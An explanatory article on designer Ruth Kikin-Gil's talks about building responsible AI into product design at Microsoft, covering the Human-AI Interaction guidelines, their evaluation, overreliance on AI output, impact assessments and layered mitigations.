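# Ruth Kikin-Gil's talks on building ethics into AI product design

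## Who is Ruth Kikin-Gil, and what has she spoken about?

Ruth Kikin-Gil is a designer who leads responsible AI work in Microsoft's security organization. Responsible AI is the practice of finding, reducing and monitoring the harms an AI product may cause, from the first idea to after release. She has spoken about AI since 2017 at design conferences, meetups and panels, and on podcasts. Her later talks centre on the claim that AI, which people tend to discuss as a hard technical problem, is "also a hard human problem". The journalist Kelly Pedro (2021) reported the remark, from a July 2021 talk to a designers' group, in *Microsoft created guidelines for ethical AI. Here’s why you should use them*. Kikin-Gil reasoned that AI affects everyone in society, so teams building with it have to ask what will keep their work centred on people.

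Kikin-Gil's work in user experience (UX) explains much of her approach. UX is everything a person sees, does and understands while using a product, and the design work that shapes it. In a 2025 episode of the Institute of Design's podcast *Design As Fast*, she said she knew of no product in which customers interact with a single model on its own. Several models pass information and actions to one another, and the user experience sits on top. Teams therefore have to look for harms in the whole product. Some harms will also remain however much the team works on the algorithm, because "technology has its limitations". For those the team needs mitigations, which are measures in the model, interface, engineering or communication that make a harm less likely or less severe. A button that lets a user undo an automatic action would be one.

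Kikin-Gil's argument is partly advocacy for design. She told the interviewer that her goal is "to enable design to shine" and to have colleagues recognize it as an important mitigation. Taken alone, the argument gives designers a role only after someone has decided to build the product, but she also claims an earlier role for them. On a panel the day before, published in full in Design Observer's *Design Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025), she divided design into two questions: what a team should make and how. The first includes whether the product is fit for its purpose and whether the company should release it at all.

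She has also made a commercial case for using AI ethically. Pedro reports that she cited a 2019 Capgemini Research Institute survey in which nearly 90 per cent of companies had run into ethical issues from using AI and consumers placed more trust in companies that used it ethically. A share that high probably includes companies with only mild problems, so it is better evidence that such issues are common than that they are serious.

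Others at Microsoft have made related arguments. In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the head of the company's Ethics & Society group wrote that traditional design schools do not teach ethics and that people often fail to see ethics as a design problem. On Masters of Scale's *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*, Sarah Bird, also of Microsoft, defined responsible AI as making systems trustworthy. For her, this means building in controls that justify people's trust, since people also trust technology that they shouldn't. uxWaterloo's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility with Ruth Kikin-Gil*, the announcement of Kikin-Gil's 2021 talk, gives her definition of responsible AI as a human-centred approach to developing, designing and deploying AI products. She described that approach as principled, collaborative, proactive and contextual. The two definitions are compatible, but Bird's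 describes a property of the finished system, while Kikin-Gil's describes a way of working for the people who build it.

### From interaction design to responsible AI

Kikin-Gil studied at the Bezalel Academy of Art and Design and took a master's degree at the Interaction Design Institute Ivrea in Italy. Interaction design is about how people operate a product and how it responds. She co-founded a digital product design agency in Tel Aviv, was art director of a startup, worked for Nokia in Helsinki and freelanced in London. By July 2017 she had been at Microsoft for eight years, first in an innovation lab, then on a strategy team, and then designing what the company calls future experiences for Office.

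Much of that work consisted of imagining products before they existed, and it left her interested in how people appropriate technology in unexpected ways. She described this interest in the biography printed with a conference talk, *Humanity-centered design* (Kikin-Gil, 2018). It bears on her later views, because anyone who expects people to use technology this way will doubt that testing a product's intended use can reveal all the harm it might do.

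She seems to have moved into AI largely on her own initiative. According to the show notes for *Humans + AI + Design with Ruth Kikin-Gil*, an episode of the podcast Design Thinking 101, she started out curious, looked for colleagues at Microsoft who were already working with AI, and thought about how it might influence design and what the ethical implications were. Aether came next, followed later by "creating her own dream job".

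Ruth Kikin-Gil has served on several working groups of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI and ethics in engineering and research. Microsoft calls Aether a committee, while Kikin-Gil calls it the company's internal ethics board in a speaker biography. In the same period, she helped write the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, 18 design recommendations that Microsoft authors published in 2019.

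In February 2020, Kikin-Gil was working on Office while also "developing and evangelizing" responsible AI practices across the company, according to the biography she supplied for a conference that month (Kikin-Gil, 2020). By August 2020 she was driving those practices in what was then the Security and Compliance organization, according to the speaker list for an online panel, TEALEAVES's *The Design of Everyday AI Things* (2020). She has worked in security since then, and ConveyUX's *Ruth Kikin-Gil*, an undated conference biography, gives her title as Responsible AI Strategist and Principal UX Designer.

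She describes the job as changing a culture, meaning how colleagues do their ordinary work. She does not want to be "the responsible adult in the room". In the 2025 interview, she said her ultimate goal is "to get myself out of my job", because nobody will need a specialist once everyone on a product team thinks as she does.

Besides working at Microsoft, she teaches design in the University of Washington's department of Human Centered Design and Engineering, where she was also teaching in 2017. She co-directed the programme of the Interaction Design Association's 2019 conference in Seattle. The Institute of Design's *Ruth Kikin-Gil*, a biography for a May 2025 summit, describes her as leading responsible AI for Microsoft's security organization "and beyond". This is the latest dated account of her post, and whether she still holds it in 2026 is unconfirmed.

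### Microsoft's six AI principles

Her work at Microsoft starts from six principles that the company has adopted for AI. In plain words they come to this:

- Fairness: the system should not serve some groups of people worse than others. In 2021 Kikin-Gil's example was facial recognition software that failed on the faces of Black women, a fault that the Gender Shades project of the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini had exposed.
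- Reliability and safety: the system should do what its makers intended, and do no damage when conditions are unusual.
- Privacy and security: it should protect people's data and withstand attack.
- Inclusiveness: people of all abilities and backgrounds should be able to use it and benefit from it.
- Transparency: people should be able to understand what the system does and where its limits lie.
- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for what it does.

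On the 2025 panel, Kikin-Gil recited five of these from memory but forgot the sixth, fairness. Her fellow panellist Liz Danzico, vice president of design for Microsoft AI, guessed "Human in control?" Kikin-Gil had argued for this idea minutes earlier, but she replied that it was not one of the six, then said that it could be.

Such general principles leave most design decisions open. A designer who accepts transparency still has to decide how much to show and when, and each added explanation interrupts the person using the product. In her 2020 conference talk, Kikin-Gil asked how to balance seamless interaction with the need for transparency. The 18 guidelines and Microsoft's product reviews are meant to narrow such choices.

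### The talks, 2017 to 2025

Full transcripts exist for two of her appearances, both from May 2025. The July 2021 talk is documented in Pedro's report, which quotes her at some length, and a February 2023 podcast in timed show notes. For the other talks, the only written record is an abstract or an announcement, though recordings of several exist. An abstract shows what subject she chose but is weak evidence of what she argued, so the early part of this history is less detailed.

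For a University of Washington seminar in July 2017, Kikin-Gil (2017) wrote an abstract that opens "AI is coming to get us. Everyone knows that." It mentions the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and the loss of everyone's jobs, but adds that "until then designers and AI can have fun together". The talk was to cover how designers could use AI in the different phases of the design process. She spoke on the subject again on 8 February 2018 at Interaction 18, that year's conference of the Interaction Design Association (IxDA). The abstract differed by a few words, with "apocalypse" replacing "dystopia". IxDA's *Humanity-centered design* (2018) is a 35-minute video of the Interaction 18 talk.

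Both abstracts describe AI as a tool that benefits designers. The people affected by AI products hardly appear, and ethics is mentioned only in the joke, as part of an "unethical" future. Her essay "AI ♥ Design" appears to have the same subject, judging by its subtitle, "How AI can enhance the design process".

Kikin-Gil used the phrase "humanity-centered design" in titles on two different subjects. It was the title of her 2018 talk, whose subtitle was about how AI might disrupt and augment the design process. She also used it for a Microsoft Design essay with a subtitle about how ethics will change the conversation about AI. A panel she moderated in Seattle had almost the same name as the essay, "Humanity-Centered Design: How Ethics Will Change AI". The Seattle24x7 notice for the panel is undated, so the panel may have come before or after the 2018 talk, and she may well have been pursuing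 both subjects at once.

Still, the panel's brief clearly differed from the seminar's. Its organizers complained that people were talking about AI only as technology and proposed to talk about how it changes lives. The author Ramez Naam and speakers from Microsoft, McKinsey & Company, and the design firms Artefact and Teague were to spend an hour discussing the role of design in systems that build themselves, technology for users of all abilities, and how to keep humans "in the loop and in control". Kikin-Gil later contrasted those last two ideas.

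In February 2020, Kikin-Gil presented the 18 guidelines to working designers in "Better together", her talk at Interaction 20. Women Talk Design's page *Humanity Centered Design*, which also lists her other talks, describes it as "a practitioner's guide". According to its abstract, the talk would cover the question about transparency and how the guidelines apply to a consumer product compared with a productivity tool. She planned to close by asking designers to share their experience with the guidelines, which suggests that she considered them unfinished and wanted evidence from outside Microsoft.

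Kikin-Gil then spoke on two panels with Jennifer Bove and Jamika Burge, both then at Capital One, and Molly Wright Steenson of Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, "The Design of Everyday AI Things", was held online in August 2020. According to the TEALEAVES event page, designers working with AI can no longer follow the mantra "move fast and break things". The page's reading list includes a third essay by Kikin-Gil, "The rise of the Demigod designer", which begins with the line that God created the world with a word. If that is true, she wrote, recent developments in AI suggest that people will soon be gods, or at least demigods, and will have AI to thank or blame.

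The four met again at the SXSW festival on 16 March 2021 to discuss a narrower subject. SXSW's *Intersectionality and Design for Responsible AI* (2021) explains an intersectional approach as one that considers how discrimination by race, gender, sexuality and other traits compounds. For example, a product can work acceptably for women on average and for Black people on average but still fail Black women. According to the takeaways in TEALEAVES's *Intersectionality and Design for Responsible AI*, the speakers wanted designers to apply this approach when both developing and evaluating AI. Neither page separates Kikin-Gil's contribution from those of the other three.

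The uxWaterloo talk of July 2021 is the earliest in which Kikin-Gil's own argument can be followed in any detail. It covered why responsible AI matters, when to do it, and what a designer could start on the next day. Pedro's report opens with her dismissing killer robots as a worry; her concern was harm that happens because nobody is paying attention. The abstracts of 2017 and 2018 had also joked about killer robots, but there the joke introduced a talk about what designers could gain. In the 2021 talk, she also compared AI to electricity and responsible AI to the insulation tape that keeps it from electrifying anyone. The comparison fits her position because it assumes that AI will be used.

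The February 2023 episode of Design Thinking 101 covered her career, the making of the guidelines and what the show notes call "designing for being wrong". The notes list that topic straight after one on AI being a matter of probability, presumably because a system that works by probability will sometimes err however well it is built, so the design has to allow for errors. In the last part of the conversation she returned to her 2017 subject, how AI affects design itself. Image generators had arrived by then, and the notes mention an "explosion in synthetic creativity", the rise of prompt engineering (the craft of wording requests to an AI system) and the future relevance of designers.

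Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) was the main subject by the time of the Shapeshift Summit, which the Institute of Design held in Chicago in May 2025. Kikin-Gil spoke on a panel on 29 May and gave the interview to the podcast host Lee Moreau on 30 May. She told Moreau that when she started in responsible AI, the big worries were about machine learning, the older kind of system that learns patterns from data to predict or classify. Those worries now look "naive" to her, but the old problems still show up in new forms, and generative AI has made some of them worse.

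Kikin-Gil divided the summit's speakers into an optimistic camp and a cautious one, and placed herself with those who say "let's slow down and have a look". She compared this to the slow food movement and said the industry was going to McDonald's. The panel's moderator also raised agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Ellie Kemery, who leads AI user research at the software company SAP, took that question. Kikin-Gil spoke about what happens to people's work as AI takes over more of it, including the parts they enjoy.

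The two recordings came out in September 2025. No later talk by her is known, so her public views predate the AI systems of 2026.

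## What changes for designers when a product uses AI?

Interface designers have long followed a few general rules, such as preventing errors and making a control look and behave the same way each time so that people can learn what it does. In *Better together*, the abstract of her Interaction 20 talk, Kikin-Gil (2020) argued that AI products can break such rules. AI systems work by probability, so they make mistakes, and they change as they learn from use and as their makers improve the models.

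Kikin-Gil and 12 co-authors had made the same argument a year earlier in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019). They noted that a system may respond differently because of a change in lighting or background noise that its user never noticed. Autocomplete may suggest new words after an update, and two people can type the same search and get different results. People can then no longer predict what the product will do, even if the update improved autocomplete, and that can confuse them, erode their confidence and lead them to give up on it.

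### Designing for being wrong

Kikin-Gil says designers have to plan for an AI system's mistakes from the start. On the 2025 Design Observer panel, she told designers to treat things going wrong as a matter of "when, not if", do what they can beforehand to keep the deviation small, and have a plan B ready. She called this "design for being wrong".

Designers planned for failure long before AI, with undo buttons and error messages. PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, treats designing for errors as a core part of any user-centred product and recommends some of the older advice on error messages. But while a conventional program can often detect that it has failed and display a message, an AI system usually presents a wrong answer in the same way as a right one. The user therefore has to spot the error, and the designer has to make that possible.

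### The 18 guidelines at four moments

Amershi and colleagues sorted their 18 guidelines by when a user would need them. The examples below come mostly from practitioners who tested the guidelines on real products.

Two guidelines apply **at first use**. The product should make clear what it can do and how well it can do it. A voice assistant that offers to help but gives no hint of what to ask for breaks the first. A music service that introduces a song with "we think you'll like" partly follows the second. Microsoft's *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences* describes how Julie Stanford, a design consultant and university lecturer, used both guidelines with a client whose customers expected the product to learn from its mistakes, though it wasn't programmed to.

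**During use**, four guidelines cover timing, relevance, social norms and bias. An email program gets the timing wrong when it interrupts someone for an unimportant message. Spotting bias takes more imagination. One tester thought the guideline was irrelevant to a navigation app, "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed that people could not set their own walking speed, so the app treated everyone on foot as healthy.

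**When the system is wrong**, people need to be able to call it up, dismiss it, correct it and find out why it did what it did. One voice assistant showed each new reminder on screen with the words "Tap to Edit". The fifth guideline in this group, "scope services when in doubt", means the system should do less when it is unclear what the user wants. For example, a phone keyboard offers three or four words and lets the person typing choose. Of all the guidelines in the list, these five come closest to Kikin-Gil's plan B.

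The seven guidelines in the **Over time** group deal with memory, learning and change. Three of them are to update the system cautiously, tell users when it changes, and show them what their actions will change. For example, a social network can explain that hiding an advertisement will affect which ones appear later. Another guideline is to learn from the user's behaviour, which conflicts with keeping the product consistent because the product changes as it learns. Cautious updates limit this inconsistency but can't remove it. Amershi and colleagues acknowledged a related conflict, that it may be hard to tell people what effect their actions will have when a complex model keeps learning.

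### How Microsoft made and tested the guidelines

The team started with 168 recommendations from industry guidance, articles for the general public and academic papers. Three members grouped these into 35 concepts, then removed any that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. That left 20. Eleven team members then spent an hour looking for places where 13 AI products or features followed or broke the draft guidelines. The team merged some guidelines, split others and dropped a few that nobody could observe in an interface, leaving 18.

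For the main test, 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers, examined 20 popular products, two from each of ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants. Each person took one feature and looked for examples of every guideline. After removing duplicates and misreadings, the team had 785 responses: 313 cases of a guideline followed, 277 of one broken, 89 in between, and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. Nearly every guideline turned up in every category. The guideline to explain why the system did what it did was among those broken most often, despite years of research on explanations. The team then reworded nine guidelines and asked 11 other experts to compare the versions. The experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine, but five still found it somewhat hard to tell the two first-use guidelines apart.

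The test is good evidence that practitioners can understand the guidelines and recognize them in a wide range of products. It doesn't show that following them makes a product better, because testers took the guidelines as correct when they recorded violations. The team also recruited all 49 testers through mailing lists at one large software company, although 11 were interns from universities around the world.

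Kikin-Gil's talks give somewhat different figures from the published ones, though the differences don't affect the guidelines themselves. The published count is 168 recommendations, from a little over 20 years of literature. Her 2020 abstract has "over 200" from over 20 years, and on the 2025 panel she spoke of 30 years of papers. She doesn't explain the larger count, which might include duplicates. The "30 years" may be the age of the literature by 2025, since the earliest paper on AI agents that Amershi and colleagues cite is from 1994.

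The guidelines leave open how to follow them and when to start. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* recounts that teams often caught interaction problems late, when they cost more to fix, and struggled to choose between ways of applying a guideline. The HAX Toolkit therefore adds three aids:

- A workbook, which Microsoft developed with more than 40 AI practitioners, helps a whole team decide early on which guidelines matter most for its product.
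- A library collects design patterns, which are reusable solutions such as an introductory blurb on what the system can do. At launch it had 33 patterns, but they covered only eight of the 18 guidelines.
- A playbook generates likely failures for a given type of product. For a search feature that takes speech, these include transcription errors and background noise.

The playbook comes closest to designing for when the AI is wrong, because it lets a team work through failures before users encounter them. Microsoft tested the tools with practitioners, but the benefits it reports are largely anecdotal. For example, one of its security data teams realized during a workbook session that its existing solution would not solve the user's problem. Kikin-Gil's team has since condensed the 18 guidelines to five for its product reviews.

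### Do people prefer products that follow the guidelines?

Kikin-Gil told uxWaterloo in 2021 that Microsoft had tested this. In Pedro's report of the talk, she said features following the guidelines "consistently performed better" on measures linked to successful products, and that people trusted them more, felt connected and felt more in control. She was probably referring to the work later published in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors were at Microsoft, and it measured trust and control, but not whether people felt connected.

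Li and colleagues ran 18 online surveys, one per guideline. Each participant read two short descriptions of a fictional office product. The product followed the guideline in one description and broke it in the other, and was otherwise the same. Participants rated each version on 13 measures, then said which they would rather use and why. In the survey on correction, both versions suggested slide layouts, but only one let the user adjust them. Of the 60 participants, 56 preferred the version that did.

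The study had 1,300 participants. The researchers discarded two surveys because the descriptions did not convey the intended difference, and excluded people who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 1,043 participants, 904 (87 per cent) preferred the product that followed the guideline.

"Consistently" is a little too strong for these results. Li and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in people's ratings each guideline accounted for, and called anything from 0.02 a small effect, from 0.13 a medium one and from 0.26 a large one. Being able to correct the system scored 0.32 for feeling in control and 0.20 for trust. But showing information relevant to the user's context had no significant effect on any measure, and 26 of 66 people preferred the product that broke that guideline. Some of them wanted to see all the options, and others worried about privacy. (The surveys described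 different features, so the scores can't rank the guidelines against one another.)

The most important limit is that participants judged written descriptions instead of using a product. A single sentence in each description stated how often the AI worked well. That sentence made little difference to most results, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that reading it could not reproduce the frustration of using a system that keeps failing. The comparison also favoured the guidelines, because an extra button takes up space and attention in a real product but not in a description. Participants were all in the United States and liked AI more than the American public does. The surveys support the claim that people like the idea of these features, which is useful to a team deciding what to build, but they provide little evidence about how people behave after a month of use.

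One of the two failed surveys concerned the guideline on making clear how well the system works, which is central to designing for mistakes. One product offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 attentive participants, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the different wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product might perform. Designers who rely on a hedging word like "might" are probably failing to warn most users that the product can be wrong.

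### From more trust to appropriate trust

More trust is good only if the product deserves it. In the survey on explanations, people trusted the product more when its description mentioned that an explanation was available, even though the description never said what the explanation contained. Li and colleagues found this concerning because it suggests that people may trust a system just for having an explanation, even an uninformative one.

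By 2025 Kikin-Gil wanted products to help users give AI an appropriate amount of trust, "not a blank check", so that they accept what is right and look deeper when something may be wrong. She was worried about overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. On the panel she described people who set aside their own expertise because they assume the AI has seen something they can't. She thought judging how much to trust AI gets harder as it improves, since the remaining error may be a subtle 1 per cent that does serious damage. Another Microsoft employee, a security leader, has written that not knowing when to trust AI is the main way people get hurt by it.

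She also recommended a new framework for preventing overreliance, which she wrote with three others (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025, *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*). The full version, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, applies to products whose output draws on a reliable source that users can check it against, such as a company database. A team first works out what mistakes the AI could make, how often, how hard they are to spot and what would happen if users accepted them. The team also considers who the users are, because people who are new to a task or generally trust AI a lot are more likely to over-rely on it. One suggested exercise is to imagine the news headline after something goes wrong.

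The team then has three design goals: to give people a realistic idea of what the system can do, show them when to check its output, and make checking easy. The evidence on how to achieve these goals is mixed, and some of the most common methods perform poorly.

Warning labels help a little. Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk based partly on Microsoft's internal research, reported that people generally aren't inclined to verify AI output. They seem to have learned from the usual notice that AI content may be incorrect, but the notice omits that it may also be incomplete. A label that appears on every answer also gives people no reason to check one answer over another.

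Citing sources can make people trust an AI product's answers too much. Vorvoreanu argued that the format suggests the rigour of a research paper, so people may see less need to check, and Microsoft likewise warns that the mere presence of sources can raise trust. Explanations can also increase trust, even when they are incorrect. Microsoft cites a study by Fok and Weld (2023), whose title states that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning that they seldom help a person and AI together do better than either alone. Daniel Weld also co-wrote the 2019 guidelines, one of which recommends explanations.

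Measures that direct attention to particular answers look more promising. One is to highlight the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability, though a 2023 study of this technique in programming tools, cited by Microsoft, is titled *Generation probabilities are not enough*. Designers can also add deliberate friction, such as a confirmation step or time to think, or have the AI ask questions. The title of a 2023 paper by Danry and colleagues, also cited by Microsoft, reports that explanations framed as questions improved people's logical judgement more than ordinary explanations did.

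Kikin-Gil's word "preventing" was optimistic, since Microsoft does not regard overreliance as a solved problem and wants teams to test every countermeasure with users. The studies Microsoft lists date from 2024 or earlier. Better models make fewer mistakes, but Microsoft notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so a countermeasure that worked on an older system could be less effective on a newer one.

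### What different cues would catch: a worked example

Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI system summarizes 1,000 security alerts and gets 10 wrong, which matches Kikin-Gil's 1 per cent. Checking a summary against the full log takes an analyst three minutes and always reveals any error.

| What the analyst sees | Summaries checked | Errors caught | Time spent | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
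| No cue, so accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same warning label on every summary | 50, at random | 0.5 on average | 2 h 30 min | 5 h |
| A flag on the 60 least certain summaries | 60 | 7 | 3 h | 26 min |
| A link from each sentence to its log entry | 1,000, at 30 seconds each | 8 | 8 h 20 min | 63 min |
| An instruction to check everything in full | 1,000 | 10 | 50 h | 5 h |

The warning label makes the analyst check more, but finding each error takes as much work as it would in a full check, because the label doesn't show where to look. Its effect may also wear off. An analyst who checks 50 summaries at random has about a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

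Using the flag takes by far the least time per error found, but it misses three errors, and the analyst may trust the 940 unflagged summaries more because of it. Checking the links catches one more error and takes an extra 5 hours and 20 minutes. It misses the other two in this example because those summaries left something out, and a link can only lead back to what a summary includes. Checking everything in full finds those two as well, but takes another 41 hours and 40 minutes. That could be worth it if either omission hid a break-in, but not if both were about a misspelt file name. Even checking the links would fill a working day with the kind of yes-or-no approval that Kikin-Gil, on the same panel, called unfulfilling.

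The flag's advantage depends on the AI giving low confidence ratings to the summaries it gets wrong. If it rated most of them as high-confidence, the same 60 flags might catch only two errors. Each would then take an hour and a half to find, longer than with the links, and eight errors would remain in the unflagged summaries. A team can find out which case applies by planting known errors and timing analysts as they work. Microsoft's framework recommends measuring both accuracy and time when testing such aids.

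## How does she say a team should turn principles into product decisions?

In 2021 Kikin-Gil gave product teams three steps: assess the impact of the AI product, write a responsible AI release plan, and keep evaluating the product. Pedro reports the steps but not what goes into a release plan. In two appearances in 2025, Kikin-Gil filled in much of the detail and put more emphasis on first deciding whether the product should go ahead at all.

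### Deciding whether to build it

Kikin-Gil says teams usually plan for "the vanilla scenario", in which the product works and everyone gets rich and retires. An impact assessment is meant to correct that with a structured review, before building or release, of whom a product could harm and how. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, who directed UX research and responsible AI education at Aether, described much the same exercise in an interview with Arora (2023), *Why UX Designers are the Driving Force Behind Responsible AI*. She pointed out that the harm may fall on people who never use the product.

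Kikin-Gil says a team should decide what to make before deciding how to make it. On the 2025 panel published by Design Observer, she said that choosing design tools and guidelines comes after a "harm's analysis of should we even release that".

Microsoft does require such an analysis, according to its *Responsible AI*, an account of how its IT organization follows the rules. An engineering team registers each new AI system during the design phase. Some answers on the registration form trigger extra requirements, for example if the team intends to publish the tool outside the company. Before launch, the team completes a longer release assessment covering the data, possible harms and mitigations. Specialists in privacy, security and responsible AI review systems that are sensitive or use generative AI.

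This is the company's own description, but it supports Kikin-Gil's account. It also suggests a weakness in the process, which is probably better at changing products than at rejecting them, because a team already has a product it wants to build by the time anyone fills in the form.

Microsoft has rejected at least one service, though only after launching it. Vorvoreanu told Arora that the company withdrew a service for recognizing people's emotional states because it conflicted with the company's principles and research had cast doubt on whether such systems detect real emotions. Neither objection depends on how customers used the service, so Microsoft could have raised both in an assessment before launch.

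### Planning the release and what follows

For a product that passes, the team decides which mitigations it needs, who will supply them, and what its plan B is for the failures they don't prevent. Kikin-Gil insists that the work is not "once and done," so the team keeps measuring after release and feeds what it learns back into the product. She also wants designers to check that they are collecting the right kind of feedback. Ellie Kemery of SAP suggested on the same panel that products should let people flag bias when they notice it, since the team can only fix what it knows about.

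Microsoft has something like a plan B for the whole company. It says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that in 2025 it formalized incident response playbooks covering 13 topics. Such a playbook sets out in advance who investigates a problem and how they contain it. This helps most with failures that somebody notices and reports. Kikin-Gil's third step therefore matters because a product can do harm for a long time without producing anything that looks like an incident.

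### Layers of mitigation

In her interview with the Institute of Design, Kikin-Gil listed five places to look for mitigations: the model, the user experience, the engineering architecture, the way the company talks about the product, and the legal side. Each layer stops some harms and misses others. On the panel, she said that after six or seven layers nothing comes through, then corrected herself with "Of course it does". Safety specialists call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but the holes rarely line up.

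They line up more often than the picture suggests. Suppose each of six layers independently stops half of the harms that reach it. Of 1,000 potential harms, about 16 would get through. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 arise in a situation that nobody on the team imagined, so no layer addresses it. All 100 get through, along with about 14 of the rest. A seventh layer would stop only seven more. Finding the unimagined situations, which is the job of the impact assessment, would prevent far more harm.

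Kikin-Gil argues for treating UX as a mitigation in its own right because some problems can't be fixed in the algorithm. *UX Matters*, by Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, gives an example "inspired by true events" in which a hospital installs an AI system that recommends treatments. Some clinicians resist it because it adds to their workload, while others accept its recommendations even when they are wrong. Patients suffer, especially women, for whom the system works less well. Designers could have fitted the system to the clinicians' routine and added features to reduce overreliance. UX researchers could have talked to clinicians and patients early enough to influence the choice of data and how the team evaluated the system.

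The example also shows the limits of interface design. A better screen might help a doctor question a bad recommendation, but women would still get more bad recommendations than men until someone improved the model. UX mitigations also tend to leave users to catch the errors, so they are a good answer only to faults that engineers can't remove.

Most of these measures need more than one discipline. In Vorvoreanu's example, user researchers find out what fairness means to the people a product affects, and data scientists turn that into a number they can test. Designers also need data scientists to tell them the system's error rates and typical mistakes so that they can tell users what to expect. Liz Danzico said on the panel that half of her UX writing team at Microsoft AI already works on fine-tuning and evaluating the model.

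### The steps applied to one case

One story that worried Kikin-Gil in 2021 was that of Gillian Brockell, a journalist who kept seeing ads about newborn babies after her pregnancy ended in a stillbirth. Kikin-Gil is not known to have applied her three steps to this case. The illustration below applies them to an invented product, a social network that predicts which users are pregnant and shows them ads for baby goods.

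In the vanilla scenario, the prediction is right and the user buys a pram. The impact assessment also has to consider people for whom the prediction was right at first but later stopped being right. In the United States, about one birth in 175 is a stillbirth, so if the system correctly identifies 1 million expectant mothers, roughly 5,700 of them will end up in Brockell's position. A more accurate model wouldn't help them, because the prediction was correct when the system made it. The team could decide at this point to drop the predictions and show baby advertisements only to people who ask for them. That would prevent most of the harm but would probably cost the most revenue.

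If the company goes ahead anyway, the five kinds of mitigation might look like this:

| Layer | Measure | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The prediction lapses unless there are fresh signs of pregnancy | Advertisements in the weeks before it lapses |
| User experience | One button stops all baby advertisements, not only the one on screen | Advertisements seen before the user finds the button |
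| Architecture | The button works across every system that selects advertisements | Advertisers who target their own customer lists |
| Communication | A note explains why the user is seeing the advertisement and how to stop it | The first advertisement, and any note the user doesn't read |
| Legal | Contracts forbid advertisers to target pregnancy from their own lists | Advertisers who break the contract |

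The release plan would include testing the button with people who have lost a pregnancy, if they are willing. As a fallback, a named employee could switch off the whole category the same day.

Evaluation after release would depend on what the team chose to measure. If all 5,700 bereaved users stopped clicking on baby advertisements, total clicks would fall by about 0.6 per cent, which nobody would notice. The team would have to look for people who repeatedly hide such advertisements, and it would do so only if somebody had thought of them at the start.

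### Reviews, champions and bug bashes

By 2021 Microsoft had started auditing the user experience of its products against the 18 guidelines. Pedro reports that a product team first learned the guidelines and practised using them, then held a bug bash, a session in which the whole team works through scenarios, tries to break the product and files the faults it finds. Kikin-Gil wanted people to understand what they were fixing and why it mattered. Filing a confusing explanation as a bug also puts the problem on a list that engineers already work through.

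The audits had become more systematic by 2025. Kikin-Gil said every AI product or feature at Microsoft gets an extensive review before release. Each division also has its own responsible AI programme, with "champions" who make sure products go through the right processes. According to Microsoft's account of its IT organization, champions also review the impact assessments and advise the teams building AI systems.

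In the security organization, Kikin-Gil's team checks every feature against five points distilled from the 18 guidelines, because 18 "is sometimes a lot to remember". She didn't read out the five. Earlier on the panel, however, she had named several things a designer should check, and they match the principles in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a page of public design guidance with the same title as the IT account:

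- Be transparent about where the AI is, how it reached its output and what its limits are.
- Set appropriate expectations of what it can do.
- Prevent overreliance.
- Keep users in control, so that they can steer the AI and correct it.
- Collect feedback on the output.

These are probably her five or a later version of them, although the page mentions neither her nor the security organization.

Under the guidance, a team uses the principles to decide whether a design can ship. Reviewers score the design from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria, leaving out any that don't apply. A design is ready to ship if its total is 90 per cent or more, and it fails if the total is below 75 per cent. A score of 0 or 1 on overreliance fails the design whatever the total. For example, a design with full marks on the other eight criteria and a 1 on overreliance would score 25 out of 27, or 93 per cent, but the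 team would still have to change it. A design for an agent also fails, whatever its total, if it doesn't make clear when the agent is active and how much it can do alone.

This is much more definite than a principle such as "transparency", and a reviewer can use it to stop a release. But a design gets the top score for overreliance if it has an approved disclaimer on every output, complete sources linked in the right places, and output and agent actions that are easy to check. The score doesn't depend on testing whether users catch errors. Disclaimers and citations have only a weak effect, so a product could get full marks while its users keep accepting wrong answers. The guidance also recommends deliberate friction, but the scoring table for overreliance leaves it out.

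Kikin-Gil wants teams to go beyond reviews and move from "process to practice", a phrase she credited to her teammate Mallory. Responsible AI would then be how people work and no longer something imposed on them, and her job would become unnecessary.

Microsoft's latest figures suggest that this is some way off. In the transparency report, published on 1 September 2026, the company counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls sensitive uses, over 30 per cent of them related to agents. Reviews are clearly routine, but their number doesn't show how many products changed as a result.

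Microsoft has also rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that turn its six principles into requirements for product teams. *Responsible AI in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) says some requirements now always apply and others depend on the situation, so that the company can update them as AI changes. Microsoft describes a wider move from checks at release towards continuous governance, which is close to the ongoing evaluation Kikin-Gil recommended in 2021. Its stated reason is that agents can change in use as they build up memory and interact with other systems.

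### What gets in the way

There is little good evidence on whether this kind of process works, and much of it comes from Microsoft. The Capgemini survey that Kikin-Gil quoted in 2021 gives companies a reason to look for harms, but it doesn't show that her three steps find them.

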